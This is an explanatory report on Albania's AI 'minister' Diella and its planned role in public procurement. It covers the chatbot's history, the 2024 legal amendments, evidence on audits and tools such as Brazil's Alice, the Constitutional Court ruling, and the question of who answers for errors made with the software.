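# Edi Rama's AI "minister" Diella and the debate over accountability in public procurement

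## What Rama announced and what has been built

Diella is an AI system owned by the Albanian state. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which answers to the prime minister, built and runs it, and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot for people using government services. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella a "minister" and gave it the job of cleaning up public procurement, which is public bodies' buying of works, goods and services. He said tenders would be "100% free of corruption". No government had given an AI system a cabinet-level title before, and specialists in AI, law and anti-corruption work have argued ever since over what the title means and who would answer for the system's mistakes. As of December 2026 the chatbot works and the law permits AI in procurement, but the government has not yet built the software meant to handle tenders.

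### How a tender runs

A tender starts when a public body needs something, such as scanners for a hospital or a new road. Officials write the terms of reference, which describe what the state is buying, and the eligibility criteria, which set out which firms may bid (for example, those with a minimum turnover or five years of similar work). They also set a price ceiling. Firms then submit bids and documents proving that they qualify. Evaluators check the documents, compare the bids and propose a winner, and the buyer awards the contract. Losing firms can appeal, which may freeze the procedure until someone rules on the complaint. Once the contract is signed, officials must monitor whether the contractor delivers what it promised. In Albania, a state body called the Central Purchasing Operator (OBP in Albanian) runs tenders on behalf of ministries.

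Corruption can enter at any of these stages, and often enters early. An official who writes a specification that only one firm's product meets has picked the winner before anyone opens a bid, even if the evaluation that follows is correct. A padded price ceiling leaves room for a kickback. After the contract is awarded, a contractor who won with a low bid can recover the money through shoddy work if nobody inspects it.

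Procurement affects Albania's bid to join the European Union as well as its budget. The country hopes to join by 2030, as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, and procurement has its own chapter in the accession negotiations. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the civil-society group European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) explains that a future member must follow the EU's 2014 procurement directive and apply the EU's AI Act to any AI it uses in procurement. She describes procurement as a long-standing problem in Albania and cites 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases. Transparency International ranked Albania 91st out of 182 in its 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index.

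Rama gives more favourable figures. In a November 2026 speech, printed in the government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* ("The new model of centralised procurement"), he said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. He also said that contracts with only one bid made up 23% in Albania in 2025, against 32.3% in the EU. He cited a score of 81 out of 100, the best in the region, from SIGMA, a joint EU and OECD programme that assesses public administration. These figures measure how procedures look from outside, but they are weaker evidence on corruption, since all of them count a tender as competitive even if it has a tailored specification and a second bidder who takes part only for show.

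### From chatbot to "minister"

Diella went live on 19 January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians reach most public services. It answered typed questions and pointed users to the right service. A later version added a voice and an animated figure of a woman in traditional dress. Pillay (2025) reported in the TIME article *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government* that by that October Diella had handled almost a million interactions and supplied more than 36,000 official documents. Users requested the documents through the chatbot, but the portal's existing software produced them. The figures are therefore evidence that people used Diella, but little evidence of how well it would judge a bid, because deciding what a road should cost is much harder than fetching a certificate that a public register already holds.

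Rama announced Diella's appointment as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 September 2025, when he presented his new cabinet. It was to take over responsibility for tenders gradually. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister, and the opposition challenged the appointment in court. Rama argued that Diella has no private interests. He said it needs no salary and "she has no cousins—because cousins are a big issue in Albania". Pillay thinks Rama promoted Diella to show that he was serious about fighting corruption and committed to advanced technology.

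A week later, on 18 September, Rama presented Diella to parliament, where two large screens played a three-minute address by the avatar. In response to the constitutional objection, the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but of duties, accountability and transparency. It also said, "I am not here to replace people but to help them," which seems at odds with the title of minister. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes, without the usual debate on the government's programme. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in a parliament of 140. Opposition politicians called Diella a cover for graft but, as Semini noted, did not explain how the government would use it to hide anything.

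On 26 October Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children. He meant 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which had nothing to do with tenders.

### The model and its four planned tasks

Diella runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on text to read and write language. OpenAI made the model, and Microsoft supplies it through its cloud computing service, Azure. According to Pillay, the agency AKSHI worked with Microsoft to fine-tune a version of OpenAI's GPT, which means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do. AKSHI also wrote the workflows and scripts that steer the chatbot's replies to citizens. The Albanian state therefore controls the instructions and the connections to its own data, but the core of the system is a foreign company's product. AKSHI is under criminal investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*,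 an Albanian news item on the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

In October 2025 AKSHI had not yet deployed Diella in procurement, and its plans were far more modest than the title "minister" suggests. According to Pillay, Diella would draft the terms of reference, specify the eligibility criteria, set the price ceiling, and check that the documents firms submit are valid. A procurement expert would have to approve its output at each stage. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, told TIME that "everything is technically logged and monitored".

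Drafting, eligibility and the price ceiling all come before any firm has bid. If tailored specifications are the main way to fix a tender, this is a sensible stage at which to intervene. It is also where a language model is most obviously useful, since the work is largely writing documents that resemble earlier ones. Setting a price ceiling is harder, because a good figure depends on current market prices and on quantities that someone has to measure. Checking certificates mostly means comparing them with official registers, which ordinary software can do. The four tasks do not include comparing the bids and choosing a winner, which is what most people would imagine an AI procurement minister doing.

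### What the law allows, and which system will do the work

Albania had made legal room for AI in tenders before Diella existed. In 2024 it amended its public procurement law, Law 162/2020. As Brojka sets them out, the amendments allow AI to do four kinds of work:

- support the drafting of requests for proposals before a tender opens;
- support electronic auctions and the dynamic purchasing system, a standing electronic list of suppliers that new firms can join at any time;
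- help run the digital complaints system, by automatically freezing and unfreezing a tender according to the response to a complaint;
- monitor whether contractors carry out their contracts.

The amendments only partly overlap with the 2025 plan that AKSHI described to TIME. Both include drafting, but the amendments add complaints and contract monitoring. Brojka's summary of the amendments does not mention AI scoring bids or awarding contracts. The complaints provision deserves more attention than it has had, because freezing a tender immediately affects the firms involved, whereas a draft specification has no effect until an official adopts it.

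Brojka finds the amendments "permissive and not specific". They list stages at which the state may use AI but don't specify the type of system, how the state would buy it or who would monitor it. AKSHI had not replied to her on these points when she published in May 2026. By then, the government had also not approved a national AI strategy, although it had put a draft out for consultation in August 2025 that included procurement among the processes to automate.

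In her paper, Brojka also says she understands from public information and her own enquiries that AKSHI will buy a different AI system for procurement. She calls the announcement of Diella and of AI in tenders political communication that borders on PR. AKSHI did not confirm the purchase to her, and Rama has continued to describe Diella as the system that will work on tenders. Both could be right if the government puts Diella's name and face on software that AKSHI buys separately. The two systems would then share little beyond a brand, so the chatbot's record on e-Albania would not show how the tender system will perform.

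### The timetable in late 2026

As of early December 2026, AI does not appear to have evaluated any Albanian tenders. In its statements during the autumn, the government always described the use of AI in procurement as a future step, but it gave different timelines.

Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister of economy and innovation, has given inconsistent dates for bringing AI into procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* ("Artificial intelligence in public procurement") reports that she aimed to do so by autumn of the following year. She was speaking in Tirana at the signing of an agreement between the Central Purchasing Operator and UNOPS, the United Nations body that specialises in procurement and project management. Under the agreement, UNOPS will give the operator six months of technical support to build its capacity, improve its internal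 mechanisms and bring its practice closer to international standards. The report is undated, but Rama described UNOPS as assisting the operator in November 2026, so Ibrahimaj probably spoke in 2026 and meant autumn 2027.

On 7 October 2026 Ibrahimaj said the use of AI in procurement should begin "within the autumn", according to *Ibrahimaj* (2026), a report in the Albanian daily Koha Jonë. This seems to be a much earlier date. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, on the same statement, also has a promise to trace public money from the tender through to "fiscalisation", Albania's system for reporting invoices electronically to the tax authority. The Media and Information Agency may have garbled the target it reported, since its headline gives only "next autumn". Or Ibrahimaj may have meant two things, a limited tool in 2026 and a full system in 2027.

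Rama's words make the later date much more likely, at least for the full system. On 17 November 2026 he spoke at the launch of a new model of centralised procurement, which the Diella avatar introduced by video, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. The model lets ministries use the Central Purchasing Operator to plan and carry out their purchases, and for the first time the government has included it in the discussion of the following year's budget. Rama said that "today we are ready to start work" on building the new electronic procurement system, fourteen months after he had promised tenders free of corruption.

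The Media and Information Agency's text of the speech gives the fullest description so far of what Diella is supposed to do. Each business would have a virtual file drawing on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates from several offices before bidding. Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the methods for examining and evaluating bids. Rama also spoke of using AI in risk analysis and said Diella was being prepared to offer "solutions with intelligent algorithms" at every stage of the process. Notices would follow the EU's standard electronic forms.

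Of these, the virtual file is the most concrete and probably the easiest to deliver, since it mainly requires the state to connect records it already holds. The significant addition to the 2025 plan is the evaluation of bids, but Rama's word "oversee" is unclear. It could mean that software scores bids for an official to approve, or that it checks an official's scoring for mistakes. The first would give the software far more influence over the result.

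He also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", which would appear soon and deal with "a range of procurement processes", according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* ("After Diella comes Gjoni"). In that announcement, he did not say how Diella and Gjoni would split the work. He said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand and that people would still make the decisions. A week earlier, at the Paris Peace Forum, he had set the goal of public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. The two statements are compatible only if "entirely" covers the preparation of a tender but not the decision to award it.

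## The case for AI in tenders, compared with audits and open data

Rama's remark that Diella has no cousins implies that a program has no motive for corruption, since it doesn't want money from bribes and has no friends or relatives to favour. In remarks that TechBriefly quoted, he said the system he plans would "wipe out every potential influence on public biddings" and make tenders faster and fully accountable. He expects the biggest benefit to be indirect, because an AI minister puts pressure on other ministers and state agencies to change how they work.

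Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London, who studies corruption and the rule of law in the Western Balkans, calls AI a new tool but thinks a correctly programmed system would show more clearly whether a company bidding online meets the conditions. He adds that Albania has a strong reason to make it work, because the EU treats action against corruption as the main precondition for membership. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed says software could make it clearer who has access to the documents and how officials process them, which would leave fewer openings for outside pressure. It could also replace verbal grades such as "sufficient" with numerical scores.

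Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pillay that governments should welcome AI that performs better than people on clearly specified criteria. He would increase scrutiny with the impact of the decision (he contrasts a $10 fine with ten years in jail) and with how far the software decides on its own instead of assisting. By that standard, fetching a certificate from a register needs little scrutiny, while excluding a firm from a large contract without an official's involvement needs a great deal. This is the most useful version of the case for AI because it sets a test that an AI system could fail. To apply the test, Albania would have to name the criteria and publish a comparison with its officials' work, but it has no working AI tender system to compare yet.

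### A fair evaluation of a rigged tender

The argument about cousins works best for the person who evaluates the bids. An invented example shows how little that person's honesty may matter. A town wants a new heating system for a school and sets a price ceiling of €1 million. The official who writes the tender wants firm C to win, and so requires bidders to have an annual turnover of at least €2 million. Three firms bid:

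| Firm (invented figures) | Bid | Annual turnover | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €780,000 | €1.3 million | No |
| B | €840,000 | €1.6 million | No |
| C | €960,000 | €7 million | Yes |

The evaluator rejects A and B and proposes C. The town pays €180,000 (about 23%) more than A's price, although the evaluator has no personal ties to the bidders and has made no mistake. Software in the evaluator's place would reach the same result faster. The threshold does not look suspicious either, because it is twice the value of the contract and a buyer may have good reason to avoid a small contractor that could go bankrupt halfway through the job. With a threshold of €1.2 million, all three firms would have qualified and A would have won on price.

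Supporters can reply that Diella is also meant to draft the terms of reference and eligibility criteria at this earlier stage, with human sign-off. Research from Brazil strengthens their reply. Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, explain that corruption often begins when a vendor helps an official with the laborious work of preparing tender documents, and the official in return bends the requirements towards that vendor or lets it overcharge later. Software that made the paperwork easy would remove one reason to accept such help. With access to business registers, it could also count how many firms would pass a threshold of €2 million or €1.2 million before the town published anything. This is a better argument for AI in tenders than the one about cousins, though Rama has spoken only in general terms of using AI to analyse risk.

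The official who signs off could still put the €2 million threshold back, and a log of the change would help only if someone outside the office read it. The software could also propose that threshold itself if most past heating tenders demanded it. Brojka warns that a model trained on tenders with hidden corruption would repeat their bias toward certain firms and make the result look legitimate. She recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption from the training data, but that would leave in the corrupt tenders nobody caught. She also calls the claim that AI will reduce corruption in Albanian procurement unsubstantiated, because the 2024 amendments list uses for AI without first defining the problem it should solve.

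### What audits have achieved

Audit-based tools leave the decision with an official and check it afterwards or while the tender is still open. Researchers have tested some of these tools in randomised experiments, but nobody could yet test Diella that way.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would inspect their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate the materials used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the resulting cost estimates with the villages' accounts. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Telling villages they would be audited reduced the missing share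 by about eight percentage points.

Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the villages that expected auditors. Olken attributes this to the auditors mostly finding procedural faults and seldom finding evidence that would prove theft. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. But the villages used no contractors, so the experiment measured theft during construction and is only indirect evidence about rigged awards.

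Brazil provides evidence on a larger scale. In 2003 its comptroller's office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had completed 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. For each audit, it sent 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two and published their report online. Because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare places facing their first audit with places that had already had one. They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20%, but they found no effect on mere mismanagement. The 8% reduction is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points, which amount to nearly 30% of what would otherwise have gone missing.

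A third experiment dealt directly with procurement. In 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This temporarily raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) estimates that the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. This is the most relevant of the three results for Albania, because it concerns tenders and the threat of an audit alone was enough to change behaviour.

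Avis and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the reasons for the fall in corruption, and attributed 72% of it to fear of legal consequences. Audits therefore need prosecutors who act on what auditors find, so that the threat is credible. In Albania, SPAK, the special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, could do this.

### How audits can backfire

Officials also learn from an audit what auditors look for. In Chile, the auditors' protocol contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions, the open procedure in which any qualified firm may bid. It had only four to seven for direct contracts, in which the buyer picks the supplier. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compared public bodies just above and just below the scores at which an audit became more likely. Those just above spent 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points less of their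 budget through auctions and 6.1 to 7.7 points more through direct contracts. Buyers justified over half of the shift by declaring an emergency. Honest officials also had a reason to avoid auctions, which gave auditors many more chances to find a mistake.

Corruption can also move to another town. Lichand and Fernandes studied contracts in the Brazilian state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015, following vendors as well as officials. The probability of over-invoicing fell by at least 29% when a past audit had covered only the officials, but rose by at least 47% when it had covered only the vendor, which then did business elsewhere. Overall, they found that past audits slightly increased the probability of over-invoicing and had no clear effect on the amount. If they are right, the estimate by Avis and colleagues is too favourable to audits, because corruption had moved from the audited towns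 to some of the towns used for comparison. However, their study is a working paper on one state, so it gives reason to doubt the size of the benefit but doesn't prove that there was none.

Reducing corruption may also not improve public services. *Evaluating the impact of Brazil’s central audit program* found that the audits had no meaningful effect on the health indicators it covered, except for a small short-run change in infant mortality under one of its two methods.

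Chile's experience suggests that if Diella examines open tenders closely but not other contracts, officials who want to avoid scrutiny will have a reason to use those other contracts. Software could also help solve this problem. Fifty checks on a direct contract would take an auditor hours but a program almost no time, so a government could examine every type of purchase equally closely.

### Brazil's Alice

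Brazil already uses AI in this way. The CGU built Alice, software that flags suspicious tenders for people to investigate but does not choose the winner. It examines more than 500 tender notices a day. Its alerts go to more than 500 users, including auditors and public prosecutors, according to *Robot Alice*, a case study from the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI). Between 2019 and 2022, these alerts led buyers to suspend or cancel bids worth more than 9.7 billion reais, or about $1.8 billion at late-2025 exchange rates. The CGU put the financial benefit at more than 1.3 billion reais.

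More recent reported savings are smaller relative to the sums examined. Nova Lei Licitação, a Brazilian procurement site, reports that Alice has led to 206 preventive audits since 2024, covering purchases worth 25.57 billion reais and saving 257 million reais, or about 1%. Both sets of figures come from the agency that runs the tool and lack the comparison group that makes the audit experiments convincing. Suspending a tender also does not necessarily save money, since the buyer may correct the notice and start again.

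Many of Alice's alerts prove unfounded, and auditors have to spend time clearing them. The Brazilian government's *Matriz de Evidências*, a record of alerts that auditors reviewed in 2025, includes one about a rule that firms must hold a certain registration. The reviewers found that the buyer would ask for the registration only after awarding the contract, and that the rule had disqualified nobody. The rule resembles the turnover threshold in the heating example. Software could spot it, but a person had to establish that it did no harm. The defence ministry's auditors once handled such alerts as formal evaluations but now treat them as a basis for advice. Their report on the 2025 work, the Brazilian government's *Relatório Final ALICE*, judged the tool effective.

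Brazil's federal audit court (SAI Brazil) has a newer version, Alice 360, which it suggests could also send specialised purchases to teams with the right expertise. The court's presentation, *ALICE 360 V2.0 AI in Procurement Oversight* (2025), lists engineering services worth $245 million and specialised medicines worth $162 million among the largest federal purchases of the previous 30 days. Few general auditors can judge the specifications for either.

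Alice and a version of Diella that drafted criteria would work on much the same documents, but different people would see the results. Alice's alerts reach auditors and prosecutors outside the purchasing office. Diella's drafts would go to a procurement official for approval, and the system belongs to AKSHI, which is under investigation over rigged tenders, as 24 Orë reported. Albania could have both kinds of tool, but only Alice has a record to examine, though the evidence for it is weaker than for random audits.

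### Open data and the people who use it

Governments can also publish procurement data so that outsiders can check it. The best-known example is Ukraine's ProZorro, an open-source electronic tendering platform that publishes tender records. A companion site, Dozorro, lets citizens and firms report tenders that look wrong. Brojka lists ProZorro among the uses of AI in procurement and credits it with greater transparency, but she doesn't estimate its effect on corruption. Avis and colleagues do cite a measured change in Buenos Aires, where public hospitals paid 15% less for standard supplies after the government began circulating price information. This happened during a crackdown on corruption, so the price information may not explain the whole drop.

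Citizens are more likely to use the information when they stand to gain from it. In some of his Indonesian villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some he also handed out anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure clearly reduced missing spending on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that citizen monitoring had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. People may leave the checking to auditors when they know an audit is coming.

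Losing bidders have the strongest reason to check how a tender was decided. Firm A in the heating example would know that it had offered the lowest price and lost because of the threshold. If it could read the whole file, it could complain with evidence. Letting losing bidders check every page of the process, as Rama has promised, may therefore do more against corruption than the AI, and the government could do this without AI.

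AI can also help the public directly by making large archives easier to search. Greece requires its public bodies to publish all their administrative decisions, including procurement decisions, and its portal now holds more than 71 million. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, converted about a million of them into searchable text and tested a system that answers questions about them. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's newsletter *Contracts, Data and Investigations*, Brazil has made its federal records easier to use by publishing tenders and awards in a standard format, with one identifier for each purchase. Neither project has measured an effect on corruption.

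### What Albania's figures can show

In his November 2026 speech, the text of which the Media and Information Agency published, Rama complained that scandals give a false picture of Albanian procurement. He compared them to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones a year go unreported. He has a point, since a list of scandals cannot show how common corruption is. But his own indicators would have counted the rigged heating tender as competitive because it had three bids.

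The fall in procedures without open competition since 2012 is still the most impressive of his figures. An official who wants to favour a firm must now usually stage a contest, so favouritism takes more effort and leaves more documents for auditors to find. But the percentage is a share of procedures, not of spending, so the remaining 2.4% could include some very large contracts.

Albania has a lower share of single-bid contracts than the EU, but this is harder to interpret. A contract may attract only one bid because a tailored specification drove other firms away, or because few firms sell the product. SIGMA's score assesses the procurement system as a whole. Good laws and capable institutions make corruption harder, but the score does not measure how much money goes missing.

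Rama also said that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of contracts in Albania, against 46% in the EU, to reject the charge that only a handful of people have access to public money. He conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure. The 93% figure, too, leaves out the value of the contracts. In Chile, Gerardino and colleagues found that when buyers moved away from auctions, small and local firms won more contracts, and so did firms that had already sold to the same buyer. A high share for small firms is therefore compatible with favouritism.

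Olken's method would provide better evidence. Engineers could inspect a random sample of finished Albanian projects, estimate what each should have cost, and compare that with what the state paid. Repeating this after AI was introduced into tenders would show whether the gap had narrowed.

### Contracts outside the tender rules

Some of the largest contracts do not go through the normal process. Albanian law exempts Emirati companies from standard procurement procedures, as Inva Hasanaliaj reported in the magazine Transitions. The government used the exemption for the redevelopment of the Port of Durres and for Smart City, a $113.6 million surveillance project with the Emirati company Presight that covers 20 cities and 28 border points.

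Even if the official statistics include such deals, each counts as only one procedure, however much it costs. Diella could not make these deals cleaner by drafting fairer criteria or checking bids, because they involve no ordinary tender. Auditors could still compare the price with what the contractor delivered, and a publication rule like Greece's could give outsiders the documents to do the same. The interior ministry has refused to release the Smart City contract, citing contractual confidentiality, although it confirmed that the contract is not a state secret.

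## Whether power was delegated, and who answers for errors

Legally, Rama handed no power to Diella. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenge to the "virtual minister" on 8 October 2026, and held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. People therefore remain responsible for whatever the state does with Diella. The ruling does not settle who would answer for a badly drafted tender or a wrongly excluded firm.

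### Two decrees and no new minister

Accounts of Diella's appointment give different dates because President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees. Decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama prime minister, and its Article 2 made him responsible for setting up and running Diella. Decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed the cabinet. The Constitutional Court's notice, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), gives both numbers and dates. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) merges the two decrees, placing Article 2 in the later one.

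The cabinet decree names 16 ministers besides Rama, and Diella is not among them. It mentions the system only next to Rama's name, in a sentence that repeats his responsibility for it. Sources differ on what he is responsible for: AI World quotes Article 2 as referring to a virtual "Minister", while Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* and the cabinet list on the Albanian Government website have "Ministry". The court later found that Diella was neither a minister, who must be a person, nor a ministry, which is an institution with staff and a budget.

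When journalists asked about the legal basis, the president's office replied that Article 2 gave the prime minister "a specific function" and that Rama himself met the conditions for office, as Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reported. Rama likewise told parliament that Diella was in the decree "as part of my responsibility" and could address members only during his own speaking time, according to the text of his speech on the Albanian Government website.

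In the same speech, however, Rama called Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and gave it a "decisive role" in spreading AI through the administration. A new unit called AI 4 would support Diella, with "full freedom to operate" and a mandate to make public bodies adopt AI in every field. Rama planned to staff the unit with Albanians from home and abroad and with foreign experts. If anyone gains power from Diella's title, it will probably be people like these, who work under its name.

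### The constitutional objection

The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitution ties the idea of a minister to a physical person and the responsibilities of the post. A minister is accountable to citizens, he said, "something no algorithm can be". He added that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service address the problem only marginally, because they don't define how AI may operate or who is legally accountable for what it does.

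DW cites Article 100 of the constitution in support of Hazizaj's view, saying it requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, but that article deals with how the Council takes and signs its decisions. Article 103 supports the view better because it requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, and only adult citizens are eligible. The script for the avatar's address to parliament included the admission "True, I have no citizenship", as quoted in Global Finance's *Albania*.

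Sali Berisha, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, announced a court challenge in September 2025 and accused the president of seriously violating the constitution, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. Thirty-nine members of parliament then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out Article 2 and the matching sentence in the cabinet decree. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law, and bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister.

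The court examined the case on the documents in May 2026 and considered three grounds on which it might have jurisdiction:

- It can review general rules made by state bodies, but it found that the disputed text affected only Rama and laid down no general rule.
- It can settle conflicts between state bodies over their powers, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a conflict and it had not directly harmed them.
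- It can check whether someone may hold a constitutional office, but it found no office-holder to check.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, which the state uses to process data in tenders. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

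The government won the case, but largely because the court accepted Hazizaj's premise that a minister has to be a person. Diella therefore isn't a minister, and the court had no appointment to annul. The ruling contradicts descriptions such as *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a note by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault that describes Albania as appointing an AI system to a cabinet-level position. The ruling may still help the government's critics. If software ever excludes a firm without an official's decision, the firm could cite the court's statement that a tool cannot take over public powers.

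### The charge of political theatre

Diella's lack of legal powers raises the suspicion that Rama created the post only for its title. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention". The opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy and programme. The parliamentary session cut short on 18 September fits this account, although the opposition's own protest helped end it.

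Fuga also worries that the theatre suggests citizens no longer need parliament, elections or demands for transparency to control the government, because "pure intelligence" can do it. This complaint is more serious than the one about distraction, and it doesn't depend on Diella having any real power, since voters who trust software that hasn't been built yet could still scrutinise tenders less closely.

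Klodiana Beshku, who teaches geopolitics and European integration at the University of Tirana, told Global Finance that Diella mostly reflects a wish to look innovative while pursuing EU membership. She asked why finding an honest minister for procurement is "such a mission impossible in Albania". Her question points to a gap in Rama's remark about cousins. If the political system cannot produce a minister people trust with tenders, people have little reason to trust the officials it puts in charge of the software.

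Brojka, who called the announcement political communication bordering on PR, also criticizes officials for beginning to plan around a political remark without questioning it. She writes that the government has published no assessment of whether tenders need AI or whether it would benefit the public.

Rama told parliament he regretted the "serious misunderstandings" about Diella's role. In a British radio interview, summarised in Euronews Albania's *Rama*, he said he wanted to speed up reforms and make up for lost decades, and that Diella had the potential to perform better than anyone. He can point to some practical steps, including the 2024 amendments and the agreement with UNOPS, but neither depended on Diella's title.

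The title of minister has brought Diella publicity. In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

The symbolism could improve accountability in one way. Rama himself promised clean tenders, and two decrees name him as responsible for the system. If it fails, he will find it harder than most prime ministers to blame a colleague.

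### Responsibility for a mistake

"Let's say that Diella makes a mistake, who is going to be accountable?" Beshku asked. Critics fear that nobody will be. An editor at the Tirana outlet Shota, writing in European Western Balkans' *Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, warns that the government could present results as objective and mathematical, or blame an "algorithmic glitch" when they look bad. Patronage could then continue under the appearance of innovation.

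In a written answer published by Transitions, Rama's office said that Diella "does not make administrative or legal decisions autonomously" and that formal responsibility stays with the person or institution that uses the system to make the final decision. This is consistent with Rama's promise in November 2026, reported by the Media and Information Agency, that decisions will remain human.

The statement rules out the simplest form of the glitch excuse, in which an official claims that Diella made the decision. But it also shifts blame down the hierarchy. Suppose the software misreads the size of the school in the heating example and proposes a price ceiling of €1.4 million instead of €1 million. A procurement officer approves it, and the town overpays. Under the statement, formal responsibility rests with the officer or the buyer. Yet AKSHI would have built or bought the software, and the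 decrees make Rama responsible for Diella's functioning. The 2024 amendments do not settle how these people and bodies would share the blame and, as Brojka notes, do not name the institution liable when an AI system malfunctions.

The statement also describes the e-Albania assistant, whose mistakes an official can usually correct before they do much damage, but it may not fit the tender system. If software freezes or unfreezes a tender automatically, as the amendments allow, no user makes the final decision, so there is no user to whom responsibility could pass.

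### How often officials overrule software

Human sign-off protects bidders only if officials sometimes refuse to sign. Experience in Poland gives reason to doubt that they will. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The low rate shows that officials can have the power to overrule software and rarely use it, though it does not prove that the clerks were careless, because the software may usually have been right.

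*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a more encouraging study from the United States, examined a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff saw a computed risk score before deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each case and could notice when the score did not fit.

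Albanian officials would need the same advantage. An engineer who knows what boilers cost could spot an inflated price ceiling that someone relying only on the software for information would miss. The procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed fears that officials will lose their own knowledge if they use AI unquestioningly, and wants training to prevent this. Staff at the Public Procurement Agency receive periodic training on technology, including AI, but Brojka could not establish whether it covers the use of AI in government decisions.

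A corrupt official who favours firm C might also overrule the software just to restore the tailored threshold. A log of changes would be more useful if it included the official's reasons and someone compared the changes with the winning firms. Very few changes would suggest that officials were approving drafts without reading them. Changes that repeatedly helped the same firms would be a reason to investigate.

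### What a losing bidder could challenge

A losing firm would bring its complaint against the public body that ran the tender. In Albania, it can take the complaint to the Public Procurement Commission and then to court. Article 44 of the constitution also gives a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful acts of state bodies. The firm could not sue Diella, which has no legal capacity, and should not need to. If the public body then tried to recover the money from AKSHI or a software supplier, that would be a separate dispute.

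The difficulty of the complaint would depend on the type of mistake. If the software misread firm A's tax certificate and an official approved the firm's exclusion, A would only have to show that the certificate was valid, not explain how the software went wrong. A low quality score would be harder to contest because A would need to know the reasons for it before arguing that they were bad. A language model's explanation of a score may not reflect how it produced that score.

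The turnover threshold in the heating example would be harder still to challenge. EU law requires review bodies to be able to remove discriminatory specifications from tender documents, so A could object before the town chose a winner. But the town could defend the threshold as a safeguard against bankruptcy. A would have a better case if the town's only reason was that the software had proposed the figure. Human sign-off would help A if the official had to write down why the threshold was necessary.

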